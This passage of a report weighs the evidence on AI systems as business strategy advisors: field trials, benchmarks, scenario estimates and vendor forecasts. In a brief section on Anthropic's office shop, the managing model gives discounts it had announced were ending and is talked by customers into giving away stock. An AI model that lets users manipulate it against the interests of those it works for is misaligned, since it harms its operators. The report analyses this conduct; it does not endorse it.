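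| Owners | Estimated effect on revenue and profit | Chance of a result this large if the assistant had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | None detectable | 32% |
| Weaker half before the trial | Nearly 10% lower | 2% |
| Stronger half before the trial | Over 15% higher | 9% |
| Gap between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 2% |

The last column comes from the online appendix, where Otis and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons they made. The loss among weaker owners, which was 8 percent in an earlier version of the paper, is better established than the gain among stronger ones. Sales vary much more among successful businesses, so a 15 percent difference between them could more easily arise by chance.

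Subgroup results often fail to replicate, but this one is more credible than most. The researchers committed to the comparison in August 2023, before the first outcome survey, whereas Novelli and Spina found the pattern among their London founders afterwards. The gap also remains after correction for the two other comparisons the researchers had planned, by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, neither of which showed a detectable difference.

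The result is still open to doubt. The gap between the halves was 0.27 standard deviations in the working paper and 0.23 in its most conservative check. The gap is weakest on a scale resembling a logarithm, which the researchers reject because it exaggerates differences between owners who earn almost nothing. Owners reported their own sales and profits, and two months is a short time to judge a change, since launching a new product may be a good decision even if it loses money in its first month.

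### Why the same assistant helped some and hurt others

In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, such as a shop on the verge of bankruptcy. The evidence was thin, and later versions dropped this explanation. The researchers trained a model on 80 percent of the owners' questions and used it to predict whether each remaining question came from a strong or weak owner. It was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, and it did no better with the assistant's answers. Both kinds of owner had apparently asked similar questions and received similar advice.

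The published explanation is that stronger and weaker owners chose different suggestions from the assistant's advice. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, many of them generic, such as lowering prices or advertising. Among weaker owners, those with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to say they had offered discounts or advertised. There was no such increase among stronger owners, who more often credited the assistant with specific changes. The owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, a car-wash owner introduced a popular detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers, and another owner found an alternative source of power for blackouts. In Columbia Business School's account of the study, David Holtz, one of the researchers, adds that stronger owners knew better how to put the advice into practice.

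A discount could hurt profits. If a shop keeps 20 of every 100 shillings it takes in, cutting its prices by a tenth leaves it only 10 on the same goods, so it has to sell twice as much to earn the same profit.

But the data do not show that discounts were a mistake in general. In the appendix, 55 percent of stronger owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41 percent of weaker ones. The assistant raised the weaker owners' share to about 53 percent, close to the stronger owners' share. The same discount may suit a busy shop but hurt a struggling one, or the losses may have come from something else. The researchers looked for explanations after seeing the results, and they had already discarded one that seemed plausible.

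The trial shows that advice can be harmful as well as useless. Suppose half the assistant's ideas would raise profit by 10 percent and half would lower it by 10 percent. An owner who picks a good idea three times out of four would gain 5 percent on average, while an owner who picks a bad one three times out of four would lose 5 percent. Persuading owners to accept more of the advice would help the first and hurt the second.

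By contrast, AI helped the weakest workers most in experiments on narrower jobs like business writing and customer support. A support agent's judgment matters less because the agent can often send the AI's reply unchanged, whereas a shopkeeper has to decide which of 24 suggestions to try.

### Would a newer model do better?

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4. The Kenyan assistant could not look anything up, and its only information about a business was what the owner typed, usually 13 or 14 words at a time. Current models can search the web, read a set of accounts and work on a problem for hours.

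Rembrand Koning, another of the researchers, still predicts that putting GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus behind WhatsApp would give exactly the same results, as he says in EO's video interview *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*. He would be right if the owner's judgment were the whole problem, but the Kenyan assistant was instructed to produce a list and leave the choice to the owner. An advisor that first asked for the shop's costs could have done the arithmetic on a discount and recommended against it. The researchers suggest in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that giving the AI a business's financial data might help it filter out generic advice.

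A trial in Uganda may help to settle this. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) registers a study of 332 small-business owners in Kampala, half of whom received a customized AI model from November 2025 to November 2026. The model is meant to help them understand their customers and increase demand. The study will measure sales, profits and business practices. It is due to end in December 2027 and has no results so far. A year of access is a much better test than two months, but the trial has only about half as many owners as the Kenyan one. If its surveys are as precise as those in Kenya, it will probably not detect an average gain smaller than about 15 to 20 percent.

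### Teaching 515 start-ups where to use AI

The largest reported gains come from a trial of 515 start-ups in a three-month online program run by the business school INSEAD (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026, *Mapping AI into Production*). The median start-up had four people, and about a third had revenue. Every start-up in the trial received access to leading models, about $25,000 in credits to spend on AI services, and three hours a week of technical training.

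The two groups differed only in what they were taught in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 start-ups in the comparison group learned standard methods, such as defining the ideal customer and testing hypotheses about the business. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes one of them, FazeShift, which collects unpaid invoices. The usual process has eight steps, with a clerk copying information between a spreadsheet, accounting software, a bank's website and email. FazeShift had AI do the whole sequence and left the exceptions to people. Speeding up only the emails would have saved little, because the clerk would still have had to do everything else.

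Start-ups that studied these cases did better on most measures:

| Outcome | Start-ups that studied the cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 compared with 6.1, or 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment founders wanted | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labor | No change |

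Almost twice as much revenue is a remarkable result for about ten hours of workshops, but a few firms account for much of the difference. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile of revenue and above. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one start-up that went from no revenue to $40,000, with four customers, during the program. Most firms in the sample started with no revenue, so a handful of such cases can raise the average a lot, as in the Italian founder trials. The increases in the number of tasks and customers are less striking but harder to attribute to a few lucky firms.

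A summary by the blogger Buteau reports another estimate from the study, that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent. This restates the study's overall revenue result per use, so it is not separate confirmation. The start-ups that studied the cases found 2.7 more uses, and 26 percent compounded 2.7 times is a gain of about 87 percent. The per-use estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses, when they may also have improved founders' choice of product or customer.

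The trial provides little evidence about AI as a strategist, because both groups had access to AI and to any strategic advice it gave. The difference was that one group was taught a set of examples chosen by people. The founders in that group used AI to write software, build products and run operations. Some also used it more for strategy, but the trial cannot isolate the effect of that use. Rebuilding a company's work around AI is itself a strategic decision by most definitions, so the result is better read as evidence for human advice on strategy at a time when a new technology has created options that most founders had not considered.

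The comparison group's workshop taught a way of making decisions, close to the method in the Italian trials, while the other group's workshop taught a particular direction worth taking. The second workshop helped more in this setting. That advantage may last only while the idea is unfamiliar, and it may not carry over to large companies, which cannot reorganize as quickly as a four-person start-up.

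According to Nielsen, the gains were not concentrated among founders with technical training or start-ups that were ahead at the beginning. In Kenya, by contrast, the owners who were already doing well seem to have gained. The start-up founders had been selected by a competitive program and taught for three months, so perhaps nearly all of them had the judgment that the weaker Kenyan owners lacked. Showing people worked examples may also protect them from bad choices better than giving them a list of suggestions.

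### Writing and ranking strategies

Researchers can test an advisor's judgment much faster by giving it written cases, but these tests measure only the quality of the advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used business plans from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition. Language models wrote strategies about as good as entrepreneurs' and evaluated strategies about as well as investors did.

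*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (Doshi et al., 2025) compared AI rankings with those of human experts in two studies, each with 60 business models. A single AI evaluation was often inconsistent or biased. When the researchers combined evaluations across several AI models, roles and prompts, the combined ranking tended to resemble the experts'. Averaging AI evaluations costs almost nothing and cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not cancel errors that all the models share.

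Both studies use human experts as the standard, but experts may be poor judges of which businesses will succeed, as the start-up consultants in the Italian founder trials seemed to be. An AI system that agrees with investors may be only as good as they are, and one that disagrees could be better. Finding out would mean waiting years to see which businesses succeed.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviews 112 studies and finds a similar advantage in producing ideas. In one experiment, outside judges rated business ideas from people working with AI above those from people working alone. In another, on product development, one person with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two people without it.

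The same review also reports that ideas produced with AI tend to resemble each other, which matters more in strategy than in most work. Cheng and Gao (2026) examined 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products, and found that the share of distinctive ones fell from 25 to 16 percent after ChatGPT's release. Part of that fall may come from the rush to build products on top of ChatGPT, which would look alike even if people had thought of them without AI. But the fall was steeper in product categories where AI can more easily help with ideas. A strategy often works because rivals are doing something else. An advisor that recommends the same good idea to every company in an industry may therefore leave none of them better off, and a test that scores one plan at a time cannot detect this.

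### Choosing research

Scientists also decide which projects deserve years of work, and several tests from 2026 compare AI with people at this. They disagree sharply.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments, read the results and designed the next experiment, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried them out. The standard for each problem was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts, and a model that matched it with half as much computing counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, and the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

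In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models read pairs of AI safety research proposals and chose the better one. The best model agreed with experts on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, a model choosing at random would score 60 percent or more about one time in thirty, so small differences between models mean little. But a model as good as the humans would be very unlikely to score as low as 60 percent.

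*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same areas later published. The agents were fairly good at finding the problems that researchers would work on, but much worse at finding the specific approaches the researchers would take. The comparison measures how closely the proposals match human choices, so a better approach that nobody took would count as a failure.

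*TasteVal* and *TASTE* probably disagree mainly because only *TasteVal* gives the model feedback. The model sees the result of each experiment and can correct a bad guess an hour later. In *TASTE* it has to judge a proposal that nobody has carried out. The two also score models differently, since *TasteVal* measures results while *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

Some business decisions are like the experiments in *TasteVal*. For example, an online shop can test ten prices on its customers and learn within days which one earns the most. Entering a foreign market or closing a division is more like judging a proposal, because the results take years and the company cannot try again. The evidence for AI's judgment is therefore weakest for the decisions usually called strategic. That evidence is also indirect, because an AI that judges safety research well may not judge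 markets well.

### Shops run by AI

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office, rather than advise an owner, with people doing the physical work. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the model sold items at a loss and gave products away, and the shop was soon losing money. Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), adds that the model did not take a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The model also gave Anthropic's staff a 25 percent discount, although they were almost all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days.

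Anthropic continued the experiment with newer models and better tools, and reported in December 2025 that the shop's weekly losses had largely stopped. One of the most useful changes was requiring the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also made a second AI system the shop's chief executive, but it seems to have contributed little. Customers could still talk the model into bad deals. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom that month, reporters persuaded it to give away most of its stock.

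Andon Labs, the company that set up the shop with Anthropic, also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Anthropic and its rivals have released several stronger models since.

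Progress from 2025 to 2026 was fast, but mostly in operations. The model negotiated with suppliers, set prices and restocked, tasks that give quick feedback. People had already decided that the business would sell snacks, where it would sell them and how much money it would start with.

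## What an AI advisor is likely to add

Because every link between advice and result has to hold, the average gain from an AI advisor across all organizations is a product:

average gain = share of organizations using the advisor × share of important decisions it changes × gain per changed decision × part of the gain that lasts

This is the gain from one decision. If each organization makes ten important decisions over a few years, the total gain is ten times as large. No study has measured all four factors together, so the figures come from different studies and the result is a rough estimate.

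### Three scenarios

Surveys of AI use give some idea of how many organizations might ask AI about strategy in the next few years. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent said their firms used AI, and 75 percent expected to within three years, but the executives used it for only about 1.5 hours a week. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 41 percent of firms used language models to generate text. A US Census Bureau survey found that only 18 percent of businesses used AI in December 2025. None of these figures measures how many firms take strategic advice from AI. The scenarios use 18, 41 and 75 percent.

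Evidence on how far people follow AI advice is scarcer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation, assigned at random. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37 percent as much as the recommendations did. Four-fifths of the participants changed their portfolios, but those who did made only about half of the suggested change on average. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

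The middle scenario assumes that leaders follow 37 percent of the recommendations that differ from their plans. This is probably generous, because an employee can change a portfolio in minutes, while a company has to persuade its managers and carry out the change. The low scenario uses one-sixth, the share of missing practices that Indian mills adopted after receiving little more than a consultants' report. The high scenario uses 85 percent, which *AI as Strategist* (Gans 2025) assumes for advice on supply chains, where good data make AI's case easy to check. If the advisor disagrees with the leaders on three decisions in ten, it changes 5 percent of all decisions in the low scenario, 11 percent in the middle and 26 percent in the high.

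Differences between leaders are the best guide to the gain per decision, because a new chief executive can act without persuading the old one. If strategic decisions account for half the variance among leaders, judgment one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.1 points of return on assets a year when the CEO effect is 4 percent, 2.0 points when it is 13 percent, and 2.6 points when it is 22 percent. The scenarios assume that the advisor has judgment that good and disagrees on three decisions, so the gain per decision is 0.37, 0.67 or 0.87 points. Assuming two disagreements instead would not change the result, because each would account for more of the gain.

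The Indian mills provide two estimates of the share of an improvement that lasts. By 2017, mills that had received only a diagnosis had kept 34 percent of their improvement in management practices, and mills that had received hands-on help had kept 60 percent. The high scenario uses 90 percent because strategic decisions are hard to reverse.

| | Low | Middle | High | Average gain if only this factor differs from the middle scenario |
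|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations using the advisor | 18% | 41% | 75% | 0.08 to 0.33 points |
| Important decisions changed | 5% | 11% | 26% | 0.08 to 0.42 points |
| Gain per changed decision, in points of return on assets | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.10 to 0.24 points |
| Part of the gain that lasts | 34% | 60% | 90% | 0.10 to 0.27 points |
| Gain for an organization that uses the advisor | 0.06 points | 0.44 points | 2.0 points | |
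| Average gain across all organizations | 0.01 points | 0.18 points | 1.5 points | |

In the middle scenario, a company with $1 billion in assets gains about $4.4 million a year, which is roughly a tenth of an average company's profit. The low scenario gives $0.6 million and the high one $20 million. These extremes are unlikely because the four factors would have to all be low or all be high.

The estimate is most sensitive to the share of decisions that the advisor changes, which in these scenarios depends entirely on how often leaders follow its advice. The gain per decision varies least across the scenarios, but only because they all assume that the advisor has better judgment than the average leader. This gain is the only factor that can be negative, as it seems to have been for the weaker business owners in Kenya.

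The middle scenario roughly matches the gains consultants seem to achieve. If a company's yearly sales are about equal to its assets, 0.44 points of return on assets is roughly 0.4 percent more output from the same inputs. Bijnens and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.6 percent for Belgian companies that hired strategy consultants, with a likely range from −2 to 3 percent. All three scenarios fall within that range, so the Belgian data are too imprecise to show which is most accurate. In the Kenyan trial, the average gain of 3 to 4 percent in revenue and profit was too small to distinguish from zero, and the middle scenario is near the top of the likely range for that gain.

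### Beyond the range of human leaders

The scenarios assume an advisor about as good as the best one in six human leaders. A future system could be better than any human leader, so differences among past leaders do not limit what it could add. An advisor three standard deviations above average, a level that about one leader in 740 reaches, would triple the middle gain for a company using it, to 1.3 points.

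AI already seems to be beyond the usual human range in at least one kind of judgment. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models and people predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects had started after the models' training data ended and were still collecting pledges, so nobody could know the answer. The models compared every project with every other in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79 percent of the pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster among 346 managers and three trained investors got about 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Combining human and AI forecasts did no better than the best model alone.

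The gap matters because a few projects raised most of the money. Several models picked five projects that together raised over 83 percent as much as the actual top five, compared with 50 percent for the best human's picks. But the test was easier than most strategic decisions. Everyone saw the same short summaries, the results came quickly, no rival reacted to the forecast, and the forecasters did not have to run the projects they picked.

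For an advisor to add much more than a very good leader, three things would have to be true:

- Human leaders share costly mistakes.
- The information available at the time is enough to reveal them.
- Leaders act on advice they cannot fully check.

Football coaches made the same mistake for decades, one that anyone with the records could have found, but correcting it added only about 2 percentage points to the chance of winning. The third condition is also doubtful. In the pension experiment, participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better in every respect changed it as much as other participants changed theirs, but fewer of their changes followed the AI's advice.

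The claim would be false if human leaders' failures come mostly from luck, rivals' reactions or poor execution, which better judgment at the moment of choice cannot fix. A trial could help settle this by including companies that are already very well led. They would gain little from an advisor no better than a good leader, but would still benefit from one beyond the human range. The stronger half of the Kenyan owners gained over 15 percent, but that estimate is uncertain, and an owner can do well among small shops without being an excellent leader.

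### When rivals have the same advisor

Suppose ten rival companies each sell $100 million of similar goods a year and make $5 million in profit. If an advisor shows one of them how to cut costs by $1 million, its profit rises to $6 million. That $1 million is also a gain to society, because the company uses fewer resources to make the same goods. If all ten get the advice, society gains $10 million a year, but competition will tend to push prices down by about 1 percent, so nearly all of the gain goes to customers and each company's profit returns to about $5 million.

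Advice on winning customers from rivals may gain the first company to use it $1 million, but mostly at the others' expense, so society gains little. Once all ten companies use it, their efforts cancel out. Most strategic advice combines cutting costs with winning customers from rivals. Companies keep more of a cost saving where competition is weak.

A trial that gives an advisor to a few hundred scattered firms therefore measures the advisor's value when most rivals lack it. The company's gain may shrink as more firms use the advisor. If competition eventually halved that gain, the 0.44 points in the middle scenario would fall to 0.22, even if customers received the other half.

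Current models may make this problem worse by giving different companies similar advice. For *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina asked ChatGPT, Claude and other models to choose between opposing strategies. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly chose standing out over competing on standard products, using AI to help workers over using it to replace them, and long-term over short-term plans. Shared advice can make companies more alike and lead them to make the same mistakes, such as a whole industry building too many factories at once.

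Csaszar and colleagues expect that if good foresight becomes a commodity, companies will compete on what they put into it, such as private data and better questions, and on what they do with it, such as acting faster. On that view, an AI advisor itself gives no company a lasting advantage, but it makes a company's existing strengths more valuable.

### A small percentage of a very large company

Even a tiny improvement can be worth a lot of money in a large company. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), build a model on this point. A chief executive of talent *T* raises the value of a company of size *S* by

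*S* × *C* × *T*

where *C* sets how much talent matters. The same talent is worth more to a larger company, so in a competitive market the largest company hires the best executive, the second-largest hires the second-best, and so on. Each company pays for a slightly better executive only up to the value that the improvement brings. Differences in pay therefore reveal how much talent differs, at least in the eyes of the companies doing the hiring.

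Gabaix and Landier use 2004 data on the 500 largest American companies. Number 250 was worth $25.0 billion, and the typical chief executive in the group earned $8.34 million. They ask how much number 250 would gain by replacing its chief executive, the 250th best, with the very best for one year at no extra salary. In their model the answer is

0.5 × 0.975 × $8.34 million / $25.0 billion = 0.016 percent

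The 0.5 reflects how steeply company size and pay change with rank, and the 0.975 reflects the distance between ranks 250 and 1. The gain is about $4 million. Even this small difference leads the best executive to earn more than six times as much as the 250th, because the best one runs the largest company.

A simpler argument gives an upper limit on the value of a better executive without the model's details. If that person would cost $25 million more and the company chooses not to hire them, the improvement must be worth less than $25 million, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. *The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2008) uses a separate model of the same kind and also finds that differences in ability among top executives matter little to shareholder value. *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat) finds that pay also followed company value through the financial crisis.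 Pay fell 28 percent as value fell 17 percent, and rose 22 percent as value rose 19 percent. This supports the link between pay and size, but not the estimate of talent.

These figures are far below the other estimates of what a better leader is worth. For example, share prices fell by at least 13 percent after a tenth of leaders' sudden deaths. The figures are lower partly because the model compares people who are all near the top of the profession. It also measures only the talent that companies can recognize before hiring, and Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that true talent must vary more. Finally, it leaves out skills that are useful in only one company, because rivals would not pay for them, while the share price changes measured by Jenter and colleagues include the loss of those skills.

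The argument about size still applies to an AI advisor, which can serve all large companies at once, while a human chief executive can run only one. If the advisor added 0.016 percent to the value of 500 companies worth $25 billion each, the total gain would be $2 billion.

### Firms that never hired a consultant

Cheap advice could also help firms that are too small to interest consultants. A typical client of the large consultancies in Belgium spent at least €240,000 in a year, which a shop with a yearly profit of $100,000 could not recover. Even in the low scenario, where an average company's profit rises by about 1.4 percent, the shop would gain $1,400 a year, while an AI subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year.

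Small, badly run firms also seem to gain the most from consulting, which is the strongest reason to think the average gain from AI advice could exceed what large companies get from consultants.

Even if the advice is cheap, these firms may not use it, or use it well. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Directors of the Indian mills doubted even free advice, and in Kenya only the stronger owners seem to have gained from a free AI assistant.

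### What the organization can carry out

Software development shows what can happen when AI speeds up one stage of a process and people still do the rest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Their estimates combine three kinds of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

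| Stage | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions of software | 30% |

Someone still has to review the code, fit it into a product and release it. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared in four app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not found them yet.

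Their explanation is a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. One step of such a process can have the form

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is the human effort at this one. The exponents correspond to the elasticity of substitution of 0.25 that they estimate, and the equal weights are for illustration. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, raising *A* by 180 percent raises output by 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of *A* would raise it by only 26 percent, because the human stage then limits everything.

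Strategy also moves from analysis to a decision, then to execution, and finally to customers' response. An AI advisor could give a board twenty good proposals in a day, but the board may have time to discuss only three, and the company may have enough managers to carry out only one. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, executives were worst at anticipating obstacles and resistance, so many companies probably reach this limit early. The limit will loosen if AI takes on more of the later work too, as in the start-ups that rebuilt their operations around it. The limit may also be tighter or looser elsewhere than it is in software.

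### Adapting the organization to the advisor

Gans examines what happens when managers are free to reject the strategist's advice. He extends Van den Steen's theory of strategy, in which a few announced choices guide all the others. A manager follows the strategist with probability *ρ* and otherwise acts on his or her own judgment. If the strategist is right with probability *s* and the manager with probability *m*, the decision is right with probability

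*ρs* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*

An AI's advice raises the chance of a good decision by *ρ*(*s* − *m*), where *s* is how often the AI is right, *m* is how often the manager is right, and *ρ* is how often the manager follows the AI. In one of Gans's examples, an AI strategist is right 90 percent of the time about a supply chain and the manager 80 percent. The manager follows the AI 85 percent of the time, so the advice adds 8.5 percentage points. When the choice is whether to enter a new market, the AI is right 70 percent of the time and the manager 60 percent. The AI is again 10 points better, but the manager follows it only 40 percent of the time, so the advice adds 4 points.

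A company could get the full 10 points by letting the AI make the decision. In Gans's model, giving an AI formal control adds little where its data are poor, because its judgment is weak, or where its data are excellent, because managers follow its advice anyway. Control adds most in between, where the AI is good but managers do not yet trust it. Gans concludes that companies should divide authority differently by type of decision and adjust the division as the AI builds a record. He also suggests that an AI strategist could help departments make decisions that fit together better by explaining its reasoning to all of them at once, which no chief executive has time to do.

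The model is a thought experiment, and its numbers are not measurements. It assumes that AI is better where data are plentiful and people are better where a decision is new and ambiguous. The Kickstarter results cast some doubt on that division, since AI models judged new products better than managers did. But the model can explain why two companies could buy the same advisor and get very different results. In the middle scenario, a company that reorganized so that its managers followed 85 percent of the advisor's differing recommendations, up from 37 percent, would increase its gain in return on assets from 0.44 points to about 1.0. If the advisor were wrong more often than the managers, *s* − *m* would be negative, and the same reorganization would increase the loss.

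## Whether forecasts of transformation by AI advisors are overstated

Few people who forecast that AI will transform strategy give a number that can be compared with the 0.44 points in the middle scenario, and most of them stand to gain from the forecast. In July 2026 BCG, a large strategy consultancy that sells a decision agent, called such agents "truly transformational". These AI systems gather evidence from across a company, test scenarios during a meeting and recommend a choice. BCG reports that clients have already seen them create value, but gives no figures.

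McKinsey's early 2025 article *How AI is transforming strategy development* describes "a new inflection point in strategy design" that could be as important as the arrival of the core strategic frameworks in the 1970s and 1980s. McKinsey, which sells human strategy advice, adds that AI will not replace human logic in strategy.

Harvard Business Review published a similar argument in August 2026. According to *AI is revolutionising strategic decision-making* (IADS, 2026), a summary for department stores, strategists have always had to simplify because people can compare only a few options at once, and AI removes that limit, so a company could screen thousands of possible acquisitions instead of a shortlist. Felipe Csaszar, one of the researchers behind the Kickstarter test, makes the same case in an interview, *At Michigan Ross, Training Students To Leverage Increased Cognition* (Olenick,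 2026), and expects companies to look completely different in thirty years.

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells models that AI advisors run on, said on Tyler Cowen's podcast in November 2025 that he ought to be ashamed if OpenAI was not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He expected AI to run at least 85 percent of a large division at OpenAI within "some small single digit number of years", according to Landymore's *CPU vs CEO*. In February 2026 he said that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune. By July he had changed his mind about the demand for an AI chief executive. The Next Web quotes him as saying that people want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO". Stuff (2026) notes that Jack Ma of Alibaba was already predicting robot executives in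 2017.

Aaron Chatterji, then OpenAI's chief economist, was more cautious in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate among eight scholars. Writing as a Duke professor, he expected AI to assist strategists rather than replace them, partly because a person has to answer for the result.

### Faster work and better decisions

The forecasts run together three claims: that AI speeds up strategy work, that it improves decisions, and that better decisions transform results.

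AI speeds up the research behind a strategy. McKinsey describes a tool that scans public information on more than 40 million companies and lists possible acquisitions in minutes. Csaszar told Olenick that his students need only 45 minutes to produce a business plan, packaging and an advertising campaign for a new company. These examples come from enthusiasts, but they are plausible.

The rest of strategy work has changed much less. Pidun, Gjerstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Corporate Strategy Function in an AI-First World*, report a BCG survey in which strategy leaders had seen consistent benefits only in market intelligence and research. Work on acquisitions, partnerships and the choice of which businesses to own had not materially improved. This finding is more credible than BCG's praise for decision agents because it runs against the firm's interest. The leaders expected benefits in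 all their activities within two years. The claim about speed would hold for strategy as a whole if companies also went from raising a question to committing money to an answer in less time.

The evidence on whether AI improves decisions is mixed. Karim Lakhani of Harvard reports that BCG's consultants did 40 percent better with GPT-4 than without it on tasks within the model's abilities, and 20 percent worse on tasks outside them. A consultant who can't tell the two kinds of task apart could easily give worse advice.

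The way an AI presents its advice also affects how well people judge it. James Evans of the University of Chicago describes experiments in which people who received a single credible recommendation from an AI adopted it with little thought. They felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. They did better when they watched AIs with opposing biases argue. The agent that BCG describes presents one assessment at the meeting and turns it into one recommendation, which is the worse design if Evans is right.

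Teppo Felin of the University of Utah argues that AI can't do strategy at all, because it learns from the past and strategy depends on seeing what others have missed. He says a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633 would have rejected the idea Galileo was then defending, that the Earth goes around the Sun. Csaszar replies that people also learn only from the past. Felin's argument would also imply that AI can't produce results that appear nowhere in its training data, but it did so in 2026 when it solved one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics. However, a model can check each attempt in mathematics, and Csaszar agrees that this isn't yet possible in strategy.

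Felin's evidence from investors is harder to dismiss. He cites a study by Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools put more money into start-ups that resembled past successes and became less likely to back the unusual ones that occasionally grow enormous. Such tools could raise an investor's average success rate while causing the investor to miss the few investments that matter most. Language models may have the same weakness. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (Harvard Business Review, 2026) found that the models favor fashionable strategies, and according to the article's abstract, better prompts and more context made little difference.

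AI therefore seems to improve decisions that have many precedents or quick results, but nobody has shown that it improves decisions with few precedents and slow results. Csaszar wants standard tests, such as predicting how share prices will react to strategic announcements. Lakhani proposes tournaments in which people, people with AI, and AI alone work on the same strategic problems. The case for AI would be much stronger if AI-assisted teams won on decisions whose results took a year or more to appear, and weaker if they lost even on decisions with quick results.

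### What transformation would require

No study has tested whether strategic advice from AI transforms an organization's results. One reason is that few companies have made such advice a priority. In a BCG survey of about 2,400 executives, fewer than a fifth ranked decision making among their top areas for AI investment.

The forecasters also don't define transformation. If it means at least doubling the average company's return on assets of 4.6 percent, the advisor would have to add 4.6 percentage points, about ten times the gain in the middle scenario and more than twice the gain in the high one. An advisor three standard deviations better than the average human leader would add about 6 points, but only if every other assumption in the high scenario also held.

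McKinsey says its research shows that a company's success depends far more on the quality of the process it uses to develop strategy than on the quality of its insights. This is another reason to doubt forecasts of transformation by AI advisors, since AI today mainly offers insights that are easy to obtain.

### An AI advisor against an AI chief executive

The fullest argument against transformation dates from 2022 and comes from two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Their larger subject is whether AI systems could take control of the world from people, but much of the argument turns on a contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisors. AI runs the other firm entirely. Barak and Edelman expect the second firm to have little advantage, if any:

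1. People can judge a piece of software or a bridge design on its own merits. They can't judge a company's long-term strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.
2. An AI advisor recommends a decision and explains how it will improve something measurable. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human-led firm can use all such advice.
3. The AI chief executive can therefore add something only by finding strategies too intricate to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of a vast tree of possible replies. The firm would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to get the benefit.
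4. Such strategies seldom pay outside games. Forecasts get worse with distance until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule, as happens with the weather.

Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They think AI advisors could also be useful, but they see less evidence for them than for AI that works within a strategy people have already set. If foresight is unreliable over long periods, an AI advisor's view of a ten-year commitment is little better than a sensible manager's.

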